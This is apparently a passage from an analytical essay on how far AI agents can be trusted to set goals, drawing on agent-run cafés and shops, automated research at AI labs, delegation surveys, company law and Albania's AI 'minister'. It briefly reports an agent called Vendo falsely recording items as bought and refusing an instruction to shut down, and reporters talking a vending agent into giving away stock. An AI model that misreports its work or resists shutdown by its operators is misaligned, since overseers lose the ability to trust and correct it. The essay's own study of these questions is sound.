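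People also pointed out mistakes in how Luna had printed the shop's logo, and intervened several times because it had not reliably followed employment law. One employee told *The New York Times* that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things. By August, two months after he had spoken of businesses without human decision-makers, Petersson told the same newspaper that the experiment proved businesses shouldn't give AI full control.

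### A café without cakes

Andon Labs told Mona, an AI agent, to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. Mona ran on Google's Gemini at first and had a budget of about $21,000, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). The agent arranged electricity and internet access, advertised for staff, and obtained a permit for outdoor seating.

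Some of Mona's worst decisions came from limits on what it could do or remember. Many Swedish companies ask customers to identify themselves with BankID, a digital identity that an AI agent can't have. Mona therefore signed a three-year electricity contract with a supplier that didn't require it, instead of looking for the cheapest. The contract is expensive to reverse, but Mona would still have lacked a BankID even if it had understood the café's priorities better. Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Andon Labs thought Mona had forgotten earlier orders once they fell outside its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once.

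Other orders were misjudgements. Willison (2026) reports that Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until staff explained that they would probably explode. Kommersant's *ИИ-агенты пробуют себя в бизнесе* reports that Mona also cut the price of an espresso from $3.50 to $1 because customers asked. Like Claudius's discounts, the price cut was closer to gullibility than to a choice of goal.

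In its first few weeks the café took in more than $5,700, and less than $5,000 of its budget remained. Much of the budget had gone on one-off opening costs, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Under Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mona eventually spent about $38,000 and took in about $9,000, according to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*. The original budget and takings totaled only $30,000, so about $8,000 must have come from somewhere else or remained unpaid. A human owner without other savings might have had to close.

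When Mona noticed how little money was left, it stopped buying ingredients, and sales stopped too. Andon Labs later moved it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which paid more attention to the café's finances and ordered less. But Mona then seems to have cut back too far. In Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026), a barista explained that Mona stopped ordering fresh food altogether during the summer because the café was throwing away unsold pastries. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Office workers and families who came in at lunchtime found nothing else to eat and left.

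Suppose the café buys 20 pastries at $1 each, sells 12 at $3 and throws away 8. It wastes $8 of food but makes a $16 profit. If it orders none, it wastes nothing and earns nothing, and it may also lose coffee sales to customers who would have bought both. If it can sell only 4 of the 20, it loses $8, but it would do better to order about 5 than to stop ordering.

This is the clearest failure of goal setting in any of these businesses. Reducing waste was a reasonable subgoal, but Mona pursued it at the expense of the profit it was meant to serve. A longer memory might have stopped Mona from buying so many gloves, but it would not have helped Mona decide how much waste was worth accepting. The evidence is second-hand, however, and a barista's explanation may not match the reasoning behind the order.

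By November the café still had no fresh food, although Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. Kenh14 doesn't name the model. If OpenAI released it after the middle of 2026, this is rare evidence of how such a recent system runs a real business. The decision to stop ordering food apparently predated the switch, and by then the café may have had few regular customers left to win back. A fair test of the new model would use a café that was already doing well.

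### Evidence from companies with an interest

Anthropic sells the models that ran the office shop. Andon Labs' main customers are AI laboratories, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, a profile on the investor's website, describes the company's aim as autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop". Both Anthropic and Andon Labs benefit from attention, and a story about 120 eggs and no stove attracts more of it than a month of correct deliveries, so the published stories probably exaggerate how much of the agents' work was absurd.

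Their reports of losses are still fairly credible, because neither company had an obvious reason to make its agents look unprofitable. Claims of success need more support. Petersson told *Fortune* that, after a year, he didn't think people could do much better than the AI at running the office vending machine. But nobody has reported comparing the AI's profits with those of a person given the same machine, customers and budget.

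Luna and Mona each hired people, and even one such case shows that an AI agent can. But a single business is too little evidence to tell how often agents would succeed, or whether a person would have done better in the same place. Many small shops run by people also lose money in their first year. Andon Labs could learn more by opening several similar shops and choosing at random which ones have a human manager.

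Petersson has suggested that large companies could test an AI system more cheaply by letting it run a shadow copy of the company alongside the real one. The company could compare the system's sales forecasts with actual sales, but it would learn much less about the system's strategy, because it would never see the results of the system's decisions.

### Agents in other people's firms

Well-documented businesses led by agents are hard to find outside Andon Labs' projects. Andon Labs has also had agents run radio stations. With Anthropic, it put an agent-run vending machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, where reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock. In 2026 about 25 *Fortune* journalists tested another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter claiming to authorise a request.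 But it lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the event.

One of the journalists also told Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, and it refused. That may have been the right response to a customer, who has no authority to close a shop, just as Mihir had none to run one. It would be alarming if Vendo refused the same instruction from its operators. Anyone who puts an agent in charge of a business should test whether it can tell customers from operators.

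In September 2026, Andon Labs announced a research preview of Pion, an agent that it says can run any company autonomously, and opened a waiting list. Pion could provide better evidence than Andon Labs' own businesses, because its users would be risking their own money and would have their own reasons for running a firm. But both the users who made a profit and those who gave up would have to publish their accounts. It would also help to know what each owner asked for at the start and how often they changed it, because an owner who tells Pion to maximise profit and then spends six months correcting how it treats staff is still setting the firm's goals.

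## Who chooses the questions when AI does research

AI laboratories hand over more of their work to AI agents than almost any other organisation, so they are a good place to see which decisions people give up last. At Anthropic and OpenAI, agents now do much of the coding and run many of the experiments, while people decide what to investigate. Researchers call the skill of making that decision research taste. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes it as choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach, and says people have a comparative advantage in it "for now".

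Anthropic compares Claude's progress to an employee's career. A new employee fixes a fault that someone else found. A more experienced employee is given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic finds that Claude can do the first two kinds of work, often as well as skilled people, but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose.

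### What "leads" means at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index's scale, from the research organisation Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would also identify the problem and put the solution into use.

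Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

A person who leads a research project usually decides what it is about, but AL4 doesn't require that, and someone else still provides the prompt. The index could therefore rise a long way without Claude choosing any questions. If a project consisted of 20 equal tasks, one of which was picking the question, and Claude led the other 19, the index would be 95 per cent.

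Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The models would overstate the share if they took an employee's casual "Claude did this" literally. If they made the same mistakes in both months, the rise could still be real, and it is too large for a small bias to explain. But employees may have changed how they write about Claude. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, as it explains in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

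In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measures that don't need an AI rater, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. That share would be harder to inflate than an AI's ratings, but it would reveal no more about who chose the questions.

Even when people choose every question, they may see little of the work agents do to answer it. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further review, and about 50 of these reached a person. Simon's employee had to make small value choices when sent to find "a good plant". Anthropic's agents must make a great many such choices, and people review almost none of them.

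### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It adds that "people still set our research priorities". OpenAI's staff also choose which findings to follow up and decide when to expand, halt or release a system. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the company set the target, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result.

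AI agents doing research need a good deal of help. Over six months, when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had intervened at least once in more than half of them. This figure excludes failed tasks. If agents had attempted 100 such tasks, succeeded at 60 and needed help with 32 of those, they would have completed 28 alone. However, an intervention counts against an agent only if it corrects the agent's mistake, and some may instead reflect a researcher changing her mind about what she wanted.

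OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research, using categories from Epoch AI. The first phase, high-level planning, covers deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. It made up a minimal fraction of the output. That fits OpenAI's account of who sets priorities, but the volume of text is a poor measure of who decides. Suppose one agent recommends in 20 words that a team should drop a project, and another writes 50,000 words of code for its replacement. The recommendation determined what code was written, but planning would account for only 0.04 per cent of the output.

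OpenAI's figures probably reflect researchers' habits as well as the agents' ability. By mid-August, the median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth were using over $7,000. According to Fortune (2026), a few people seemed comfortable running many agents, while most used them sparingly and hesitantly. A researcher who doesn't yet trust an agent with a week's work is unlikely to ask it what to study next, even if it could give a good answer.

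### Agents working on someone else's question

Agents have done best on problems that people chose and could score. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared what they found.

The score measured how much the humans and the agents closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent. If the weak supervisor scored 60 per cent and the strong model 80 per cent, for example, the humans would have reached 64.6 per cent and the agents 79.4 per cent.

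The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, but their computing cost only about $18,000. More seriously, the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents had found a very good answer to the scored problem, but it worked less well on the problem the score was meant to represent. People had chosen both the problem and the scoring rules, and Anthropic says setting the direction was the only meaningful human role.

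In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated alignment researchers, agents that study how to make AI systems behave as intended, had also succeeded in fixing failures that people selected. Selecting failures takes judgement. For example, if a model refuses to help a user write a harsh letter to a relative, somebody has to decide whether the refusal is a fault before an agent can fix it.

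An independent test was less favourable to the agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, which couldn't have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol.

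Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question differently. But people had already found the questions worth asking, and the agents still didn't produce research that the people who knew those questions best would accept. Research taste also includes judging which results to trust. A system that can't do this will have trouble choosing its next question, because that choice depends on which earlier results it accepts.

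### Choosing the next experiment

Anthropic tested one part of research taste. In sessions where its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, it found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to each detour and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

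Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice was known to have gone badly, which meant that many other suggestions would have looked better. It acknowledges that this isn't a fair contest between people and models. As a check, it also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

How well the models would do in ordinary research depends on how often researchers make poor choices. Suppose Mythos Preview has the better idea 64 per cent of the time when a researcher's choice has room for improvement, and 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If 30 per cent of researchers' choices have room for improvement, the model would have the better idea in 0.3 × 64 + 0.7 × 20 = 33 per cent of cases. For that figure to pass half, over two-thirds of researchers' choices would have to be poor. Even below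 half, a researcher who could recognise the better suggestion would gain from asking the model.

The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage, because every model was tested on the same 129 moments. Mythos Preview won about 17 more of them than Opus 4.5. But the judge had information only about how the researcher's choice turned out, so it had to estimate how the model's would have. It may have rated suggestions higher merely because they sounded sensible or resembled its own.

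In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had experts compare research ideas by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ideas by specialists in language processing. The experts didn't know which ideas were which, and they rated the AI ideas as more novel. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers randomly assigned AI and human ideas to 43 experts, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the result. When other experts reviewed the papers, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

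Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and a newer one might keep its lead. But whichever model wrote a proposal, a reader can't tell whether the technique will fail on real data or whether a simpler one would work just as well. Tests that rate AI's research questions on paper, including Anthropic's next-step test, are therefore likely to overrate ideas that read well.

### Faster research with people still choosing

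METR published an outside study of Anthropic in November 2026. Its staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

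METR found that people remained in control of the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, but it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). In a reply, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said one of METR's conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

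Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to the commentator thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further, but the redactions covered its analysis of bottlenecks.

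Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, a far larger gain than the doubling in the pace of progress. The difference may be due to the time people still need to choose questions and judge results, but people may also be waiting for computers or overestimating how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had found an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

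If METR's estimate is roughly right, AI can greatly speed up research without having research taste. Whether human taste becomes more valuable depends on how many questions a laboratory can pursue. Suppose a researcher pursues 10 questions a year, of which 3 lead somewhere. Someone with better taste might have 4 successes instead of 3. If AI lets each of them pursue 20 questions, better taste adds two successes instead of one. But if computing became so cheap that the laboratory could try all 100 questions on its list, neither person's choice among them would matter.

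Anthropic reports that its employees now produce far more ideas and projects than it can pursue, which makes prioritising more important. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that hiring managers there increasingly stress autonomy and judgement over technical expertise. They also found that human attention had become the bottleneck, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

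This is some of the most direct evidence for the economic claim, but it comes from one company's study of itself and covers what managers look for, not what they pay. The company has also been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. Anthropic describes a career in which people spend years solving problems set by others before they choose their own, so a laboratory that hires few beginners may later run short of people with taste.

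### A lasting human strength, or the next skill to be automated

Anthropic's essay sets out both possibilities. More data and computing might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case further progress would need a new idea. Or AI systems might acquire that judgement in time, as they learnt to explain why a joke is funny. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher that can generate research questions by March 2028, according to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*. Both companies have reason to expect their products to improve, but their forecasts are not evidence that they will.

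Research taste is partly prediction. A researcher who says that one change to a training method is more promising than another is making a factual claim that an experiment can often test within days. AI laboratories run very many experiments and keep the results, so they have something close to the score that Csaszar wants for strategy. A system trained on all those results would very probably learn, eventually, to choose the next experiment as well as a person does. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is flawed evidence, but it is consistent with the early part of that process.

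Large changes of direction give an AI system much less to learn from. Anthropic notes that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current LLMs, arrive years apart. A laboratory could automate most of its research without ever automating these large choices, because most progress comes from small improvements. But a drinks company that launches a major product every three years has few small, quickly scored choices. Success at picking experiments would therefore be weak evidence that AI could pick the company's strategy.

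A laboratory could learn more about whether AI can choose good research questions by extending the method that Si and colleagues used. It could collect ten questions from agents and ten from senior researchers, give each question the same budget, and have judges who don't know who proposed each question evaluate the results a year later. If the agents' questions did as well as the researchers', that would be strong evidence against the claim that AI lacks research taste.

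The judges would still need a view of what the research is for, which no experiment can supply. In a sample week in July, Anthropic gave about 6 per cent of its research computing to safety work. An agent could estimate what another 6 per cent would achieve, but whether safety deserves it depends on how much the company values making a model safer compared with having it sooner. Even a system at AL5, which would find its own problems, might do so to serve a goal that people had set.

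People also have to carry out such decisions. In August, after signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted where staff could run it. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, computing used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in a week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing, so the total hardly changed.

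## What people delegate, and who answers for the decision

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, studied delegation in a much wider range of jobs than those at AI laboratories. Between January and May 2025, they asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own work, and they had 52 AI experts rate the same 844 tasks. Both groups judged how much human involvement a task needed, on a five-point Human Agency Scale:

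- H1: the agent does the task alone;
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input;
- H3: the person and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone;
- H4: the agent needs human input to succeed;
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

In 47.5 per cent of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The two groups agreed on 26.9 per cent, so workers wanted less involvement in the remaining quarter. Equal partnership was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations.

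### Organising and prioritising work

Shao and colleagues also grouped the tasks into 27 skills and ranked the skills by how much human involvement the experts thought they required. Organising, planning and prioritising work came first, and developing objectives and strategies came fifth. The top result is weaker evidence that people must set priorities than it first appears, because it rests on only six tasks and the skill's definition includes planning one's own work, which mostly means setting subgoals. The strategy result rests on 17 tasks. Building and maintaining relationships came last, based on a single task, and that ranking fits badly with the paper's conclusion that interpersonal skills will matter more.

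The ranking also reflects what AI experts believed in early 2025. These experts, nearly half of them doctoral students, were rating other people's jobs. They rated mathematician as one of only two occupations where most tasks needed continuous human involvement. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts have since cast some doubt on that rating. One mathematician in the survey had wondered whether AI could come up with something new, rather than solve problems that people had crafted, and the manuscripts don't settle that question.

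The scale is a better measure of what AI can do than of what it should be allowed to decide. Workers rated how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A manager who thinks AI could rank her projects well but shouldn't be the one to do it can't express that view in her answer.

Workers were also asked how much they wanted AI to do each task for them completely. Two of the editors' tasks, choosing which stories to assign and deciding how much space each deserved, were among the 20 that workers least wanted to automate. But a research scientist's task of approving and adjusting budgets, which also means deciding what matters most, was among the 20 they most wanted to automate. People seem more willing to hand over some kinds of prioritising than others. The average ratings behind these rankings are rough, however, because tasks had at most about eight ratings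 each on average.

### What users hand over in practice

Since early 2025, Anthropic has tracked how people use Claude. Its *Economic Index* reported that year that "directive" conversations, in which a user hands over a complete task, had risen from 27 to 39 per cent. The trend did not continue steadily. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reported that 52 per cent of conversations were collaborative and 45 per cent automated by November 2025. PPC Land reports that the collaborative share was 53 per cent in February 2026.

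But those figures come from the chat product, and much of the delegation has moved to other products. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decides for itself. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a product for longer agentic work, than in chat and Cowork, a product for office tasks. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more of the work on the same kind of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post went back and forth 13 times in chat or Cowork, but contained a single human prompt in Claude Code. A gap remained when the products ran on the same model, so the product seemed to matter more than the model.

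If Hullman is right that people revise their goals as they work, the number of exchanges matters. A user who goes back and forth 13 times has many chances to change her mind about what she wants, while one who writes a single prompt has to know at the start.

None of these measures shows who chose the goal. If the coffee firm's owner tells Claude to write a post announcing the can, the conversation counts as automated, even though she chose the aim. It counts as collaborative if she spends an hour asking what her firm should do next and adopts Claude's answer, even though Claude supplied the strategy. People could therefore keep deciding strategy as automation rises, or hand it to Claude while most conversations still count as collaborative.

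In the spring of 2026, Anthropic also surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 replies to records of what respondents did. Managers made up 23 per cent of respondents, but management tasks made up 4 per cent of sessions, so managers apparently use Claude mostly for other work. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement and awareness of context. Those with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than beginners did.

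These opinions come from one company's regular customers, only 12 per cent of whom were women. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, perhaps because AI enthusiasts delegate more.

What people say they would delegate is a poor guide to what they do delegate. In the data Shao and colleagues examined, the ten occupations in which workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26 per cent of Claude use. Some of those workers may have lacked access to Claude or had employers who forbade it. Claude users also said AI could do more of their work than Anthropic observed people in their occupations giving it. Neither survey asked executives whether they would let an AI system commit their company to a strategy, and a board that answered yes might act differently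 when it had to decide.

### Who can be a company director

Company law limits who can hold the formal power to decide, whatever executives would like to delegate. In law, a natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company or other organisation.

| Jurisdiction | Who can be a director | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware, where many large American companies are registered | Natural persons only | General Corporation Law, section 141 |
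| United Kingdom | At least one natural person; other directors may be companies | Companies Act 2006, section 155 |
| Germany, for stock corporations | Natural persons only, on both the management and supervisory boards | Stock Corporation Act, sections 76 and 100 |

Companies can be directors under the British rule, but AI systems can't, because they aren't legal persons. An owner could partly get around this by appointing a second company as a director and having that company follow an AI system's advice. In 2015 Parliament passed a stricter rule that would require nearly all directors to be human, but ministers hadn't brought it into force ten years later. The stricter rule was meant to stop people from hiding behind chains of companies, so rules like this are weak evidence that lawmakers have considered and rejected AI directors.

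Directors can delegate much of their work, but they keep the duty to supervise it. After the trader Nick Leeson's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, an English court disqualified several of the bank's former directors. The judge held that directors may trust the people they delegate to, but must still understand the business well enough to oversee them. The Companies Act also requires directors to exercise independent judgement. German law requires the management board to run the company on its own responsibility. In 2011, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that board members who rely on an expert must give the expert the full facts and check for themselves that the advice is plausible.

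Delaware's best-known case on careless approval is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Trans Union's directors agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting. They relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and hadn't read the agreement. The state's Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. A year later, Delaware let companies protect directors from damages for carelessness, so directors who approve an AI system's plan without reading it may breach their duty but not have to pay damages.

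Delaware directors also have a defence if they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers or from carefully chosen experts. The statute describes the expert as a "person", so a director who relied directly on an AI system might not qualify. The defence would be easier to use if an officer presented the same analysis to the board as her own report, even if she had not checked it.

None of these rules stops a board from adopting a strategy that an AI system wrote. Under British law, a person whose instructions a company's directors usually follow is a "shadow director" and has many of a director's duties. An AI system whose advice the board always followed would fit this description except that it isn't a person. The directors would therefore keep the duties and answer for decisions they no longer made.

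### AI systems with a seat or a title

Several organisations have announced AI board members. In 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board, and news reports described it as having an equal vote. Hong Kong law didn't allow a program to be a director, so VITAL was in effect an observer. The human members reportedly agreed not to invest in a company without VITAL's support. That would have given it a veto, but they could have withdrawn it at any time.

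International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, appointed a system called Aiden Insight as a board observer in February 2024. Its role was to analyse data and advise the directors, without a vote. In October 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced that a system called SKAI would vote on its board.

One vote on a nine-member board changes the result only if the other eight members split four to four. That would happen 27 per cent of the time if each of them voted by tossing a coin, but it is rarer in practice because directors usually agree before they vote. An AI adviser that persuaded the chair before the meeting could have much more influence than one with a vote. Announcements like these are good evidence of a system's title but not of its influence, which would be easier to judge from minutes showing how often the board changed its mind because of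 the system.

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI system called Diella a minister of state with a role in public procurement, and promised that public tenders would be free of corruption. Diella had begun as a chatbot that helped citizens use the government's online services. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) quotes Rama as saying that the government was delegating only the rapid processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and suggested the programmer.

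Almost a year after Diella became a minister, it had no staff or budget, and the government had named nobody as legally responsible for its decisions, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. The article cites an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that found Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who must answer for any decisions Diella makes.

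The government still uses Diella as a spokesperson, including in a November 2026 video message presenting a new model of centralised procurement (JavaNews.al, *Më pak burokraci*, 2026). Rama has also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni (24 Orë, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). An undated government notice sets autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement (Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*). So far, Diella is better evidence about political publicity than about what happens when an AI system allocates public money.

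### Goals and the people who live with them

One argument for keeping authority with people, even if AI would decide better, is that those who have to live with the result should choose the goal. If the canned coffee fails, the owner may lose her firm, while the agent that recommended it loses nothing. She may also value having made the choice. Daron Acemoglu argues in an opinion piece for Gulf Times that people learn and find purpose by making decisions, and would lose much of this if agents decided for them. He wants AI to advise people and leave the decision to them.

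This is a good argument for letting the owner take risks with her own money. It is a weaker argument for letting executives take risks, because they often decide for people who bear more of the consequences than they do. The two roasters who would lose their jobs have at least as much at stake in the launch as the owner, and she could decide without asking them. If the people who bear the results should set the goals, the roasters should have a say, and it matters less whether a person or a machine works out the plan. An AI system that interviewed all nine people and looked for a plan most of them could accept might respect this principle better than the owner does.

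Acemoglu worries mainly about bargaining. Suppose a contract between the coffee firm and a canning plant would create a gain of £10,000. Two people might split it evenly. An AI agent that never gives way could hold out for £7,000 and leave a human counterpart with £3,000. If both sides used such agents, each demanding £7,000, there would be no contract. Acemoglu thinks most people lack both the nerve and the wish to bargain so hard, and that a person advised by AI could still choose to compromise.

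The owner could avoid this outcome without joining every negotiation by instructing her agent to accept a fair split. But a bargainer gains from being unable to back down. If the plant knows she can overrule her agent, it has less reason to accept the agent's demand. She would therefore get better terms by giving up the power to intervene, at least until the plant did the same. This is a reason for rules that apply to every firm, since an owner who alone kept control would be the one who had to compromise.

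### Having someone to answer for it

Another argument, from Olenick, is that someone must be answerable for the decision, and a court can punish a director but not an AI system. People harmed by a decision may also want an explanation from someone who could have chosen otherwise.

Those needs don't all require a human decision. Insurance could compensate the injured, and a firm already answers for its employees' mistakes at work even if its directors didn't approve each action. The owner could similarly accept responsibility for everything her agent does. But accountability requires that she have a real chance to prevent the harm. Punishing her for a decision she couldn't understand or stop would be unfair, and it wouldn't improve the next decision. This supports naming a responsible person and giving them the information, time and power to intervene, which is more than Albania did for Diella,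 but it doesn't mean a person has to make every choice.

### Commitments and consent

A strategy also needs other people to act on it. The roasters will learn to run a canning line, and the bank will lend money for it, only if they believe the firm will keep to its plan. Someone who thinks commitment requires consent would say that an AI system can't promise this, because it has nothing of its own to put at risk and the owner could replace it at any time.

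The legal question is easy. Firms already make binding contracts through software, such as trading programs, because people have authorised the software to act for them. Winning people's willing cooperation is harder. In Gans's model, managers follow an AI strategist readily in some areas and reluctantly in others, so experiments are needed to find out whether staff would accept one. If roasters worked just as hard for a plan that an AI system chose by a procedure they had agreed to, the need for their consent would be no reason to insist on a human strategist.

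In politics, consent also means being able to remove those in charge. Albania's parliament approved a government that included Diella, but voters can't punish Diella at an election in any way that matters to it. They can vote out Rama, but they may not do so if he persuades them that Diella's decisions are not his.

### Unreliable executives

Human decision makers are often careless or biased, and some are corrupt. This was Rama's reason for appointing Diella. He told interviewers that Albania was "a country of cousins", where everybody knows somebody, and said that technology has no friends. If an AI system did award contracts more fairly, insisting on human decisions would harm taxpayers and honest bidders.

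But people still control the system. In late 2025, prosecutors put the head and deputy head of the agency that built Diella under house arrest over alleged tender rigging. Neither has been convicted, and El País (Uruguay) reports no sign that anyone used Diella to commit an offence. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told the newspaper that AI in a system without integrity could become a black box that concentrates power.

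Her point holds even if AI systems are corrupted no more often than people are. Suppose 100 officials each award the same number of contracts and 5 of them take bribes. About 5 per cent of contracts are then corrupt. If one AI system replaces all the officials, and there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody has corrupted its administrators, the expected share is the same. But there is now a 5 per cent chance that every contract is affected, and there are no honest officials whose awards would make the corrupt ones look suspicious.

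Human accountability can fail in Albania too. Prosecutors accused the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, of breaking the rules on equal treatment in public tenders, and by February 2026 the Constitutional Court had barred her from exercising her functions. Rama criticised the ruling and refused to let parliament lift her immunity, according to El País. Having a named person to blame is of limited use if her allies can protect her. Still, prosecutors could accuse her and a court could act against her, which would be impossible if no person were responsible for the decision.

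Executives' unreliability is therefore a good reason to let AI check their decisions, and a reason to let it make some of them where outsiders can inspect the results. It is a weaker reason to give an AI system final authority, because the executives who can't be trusted to award contracts may also choose the system, set its goal and decide who may examine it.

### Approvals that nobody reads

Keeping people in charge achieves little if they approve whatever they receive. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. This is a sensible use of scarce attention, but it moves the judgement about what people should review from employees to the tools.

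An overloaded reviewer may do better to read a few decisions carefully than to glance at all of them. Suppose an agent makes 200 decisions a week, 5 per cent of them bad, and the coffee firm's owner has time to examine 10. If she picks them at random, she has a 40 per cent chance of finding a bad one in the first week and an 87 per cent chance within four weeks, so she would soon learn that the agent had a recurring fault. But if just one of the 200 decisions would wreck the firm, she would have only a 5 per cent chance of examining it.

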